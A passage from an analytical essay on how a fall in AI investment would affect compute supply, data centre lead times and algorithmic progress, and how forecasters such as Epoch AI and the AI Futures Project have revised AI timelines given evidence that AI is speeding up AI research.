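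Short chip lives would worsen the effect of a fall in spending, but only after a delay. If chips lasted only three years, the huge batch installed in 2026 would go out of use in 2029. With spending halved, new chips would do little more than replace that batch, and the total stock of chips would grow by only 4% that year.

Frontier labs' compute could grow faster than the world's stock of compute if they took a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI a data centre equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, which xAI had built for its own models.

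The two labs can't keep increasing their share of AI compute for long. If they started 2026 with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their own that year while the world's tripled, they would end the year with about 27 of the 100 units in the table. With flat world spending, they could quadruple again in 2027 by taking 57% of all AI compute. A third fourfold increase would require far more chips than would exist. Google and Meta also have their own labs to supply, so the real limit would probably come sooner.

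### Lead times

Epoch AI argued in 2025, before the recent surge in spending, that lead times grow with project size. The table gives its estimates.

| How a lab gets more compute | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre and its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
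| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times, so investors who expand in steps wait longer each time to see what the last expansion earned. In 2025 OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

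So far growth has sped up instead. OpenAI more than tripled its power capacity in 2025 and expected to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would mean growth of about 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than in 2025 but faster than Epoch AI's original estimate of 2.2-fold.

Epoch AI's forecast of a delay wrongly assumed that investors would wait to see what one round of spending earned before funding the next. Hyperscalers signed contracts for several years ahead before they knew what the last round had earned, and Anthropic's revenue grew so quickly that investors saw good results early. Epoch AI had allowed for some of this, noting that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days and that companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Most of the delay it forecast falls after 2027, so its argument could still prove right.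 Bloomberg Intelligence recently cut its neocloud forecasts, citing permits and slow construction among its reasons.

Lead times would also delay the effect of a bust on data centre openings. Suppose that cloud companies stopped starting new data centres at the beginning of 2027 and resumed two years later, and that each one took two years to build. Sites begun in 2025 and 2026 would keep opening until the end of 2028. None would open in 2029 or 2030, by which time share prices might have recovered. Chips and servers make up most of the cost of a data centre, and chip purchases would fall and recover sooner than openings because buyers can order or cancel chips much later than buildings.

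### Cheap chips and missing experiments

A bust would leave some companies with chips they couldn't use profitably. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* suggests that AI companies with enough cash could then buy compute at "cents on the dollar" and perhaps speed up their research. Shane Greenstein, a Harvard economist, points out in the same article that AI data centres are poor at storage and most other ordinary computing. Surplus chips would therefore probably stay in AI work.

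If rents halved, a lab with $10 billion to spend could rent twice as much computing. The labs with the largest contracts would benefit least. Anthropic, for example, owes $70.7 billion for the year to September 2027, at prices it agreed during a shortage. A lab inside a rich company, or a newcomer with money and no commitments, could benefit much more. Contracts do, however, keep chips running for a lab that can still pay.

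Better algorithms would also help make up for lower spending. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result about 3.5-fold a year, although their data are consistent with anything from about 2-fold to 37-fold. In their model, however, this progress comes from experiments that also need compute, so a slump would slow it too.

Experiments are also tempting to cut. A lab short of money might protect the training run for its next AI model, which it needs to keep customers, and give its researchers fewer chips for trying out ideas. If training compute kept growing but experimental compute did not, horizon growth would gradually fall by about half. The next model might look fine, but the damage would appear in later ones.

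On these estimates, losing people matters less than losing compute. Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model, based on a finding that OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth halved but hiring continued, horizon growth fell by about 45% instead of 50%. If compute kept growing fourfold a year but hiring stopped, the same equation implies a fall of about 14%. These calculations treat all researchers as alike, so they do not account for the harm done when an experienced team breaks up, as happened in the AI winter of the late 1980s.

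### How forecasters treat investment

Benjamin Todd thought in 2024 that a crash in AI shares would make it harder for companies without revenue to raise money, and might lead him to expect transformative AI a couple of years later. Nvidia's shares had lost at least half their value in 2018 and again in 2022, and option prices then implied about a 15% chance of another such fall within a year. He also warned against assuming that investment would keep growing at its recent rate.

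Todd later put more weight on the difference between share prices and spending. In reply to a reader, he wrote that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot, but that shares could crash without causing one, because the hyperscalers' older businesses bring in money even in bad times. Much of the next two years' growth in compute would also come from orders already placed. He conceded that the hyperscalers were less of a safeguard than when he first wrote, since they were spending more of their revenue on AI and borrowing more for it. The negative cash flows of 2026 support this.

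Transformer was too sweeping when it claimed in 2025 that almost no forecast of human-level AI allowed for a fall in investment. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared AI progress with their own scenario, in which AI automates first programming and then AI research during 2027. They found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and said they expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in future. However, they were forecasting a gradual slowdown in growth rather than a bust.

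In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) began using revenue to estimate when AI will be able to replace a lab's programmers, because they disliked relying on time horizons alone. A price war could distort these estimates by holding down revenue while AI kept improving. A funding boom among AI start-ups could also distort them by temporarily raising the labs' sales without any change in what AI can do.

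Lowering recent forecasts to allow for a bust would have made most of them less accurate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) and the general public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed $100 billion in July. AI experts underestimated progress by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasters did better in an earlier Epoch AI survey about benchmark scores in 2025. Their median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, though they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

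Both exercises cover a period when money was plentiful. They show that forecasters were too cautious about a boom, but they provide little evidence of how well forecasters would predict its end.

### If AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude the possibility that AI becomes good enough at research to improve its own algorithms, and that the improved AI then finds further improvements on the same chips. Progress could then accelerate even if compute stopped growing. They say their model applies only until this happens.

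Evidence is growing that AI already speeds up AI research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This pilot compared two AI models on one well-defined task, so it doesn't measure how much faster a whole lab works with AI.

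In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR found that much of this evidence could be read in several ways.

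The estimate nevertheless had a large effect on the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2027 scenario. In April, one member had moved their median date for an AI that could replace a lab's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). A company with such an AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers than swap the AI for the best human team in the world. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

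They calculate that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. A result this surprising is a good reason to change the forecast, but also to question whether the estimate is too high. Their simpler methods, some of which don't use METR's estimate, give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

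By a rough calculation, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% if hiring continues. If AI research labour made progress 1.7 times as fast as before, it would nearly offset that reduction, leaving horizon growth at 94% of its historical pace. That is only a little over half of the current pace, so a slump would still delay capabilities.

AI agents would have to keep getting more useful to fully offset a slowdown in compute growth. If compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold a year, the version of the model with researchers implies that research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep the horizon growing at the same rate. AI agents could supply that labour, but they run on chips too. Epoch AI's figures imply that efficiency gains raised the number of agents a given amount of compute can run about 1.8-fold in a year. At that rate,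 a lab that doubled its compute each year could run 3.6 times as many agents each year, and each agent would also have to become nearly twice as productive every year. The equation may also overstate how much extra labour helps, because it assumes that more thinking can replace experiments. If researchers can only learn whether an idea works by training an AI with it, extra agents will mostly wait for chips.

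The effect of a bust therefore depends heavily on its timing. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, spending cuts in 2027 will come too late to delay capabilities much by reducing the supply of chips, because most of that year's capacity is already under construction or contract. Cuts could still have an effect by leaving labs short of cash. Anthropic has cash from its share sale, but OpenAI was still struggling to fill its latest funding round in December, and a lab that couldn't pay its bills would lose access to chips long before they wore out.

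If automated research is instead due around 2030, a slump in 2027 and 2028 would come at a very bad time for the labs. They would lack the data centres that companies didn't start building in those years, just when AI systems became good enough to use them for research.
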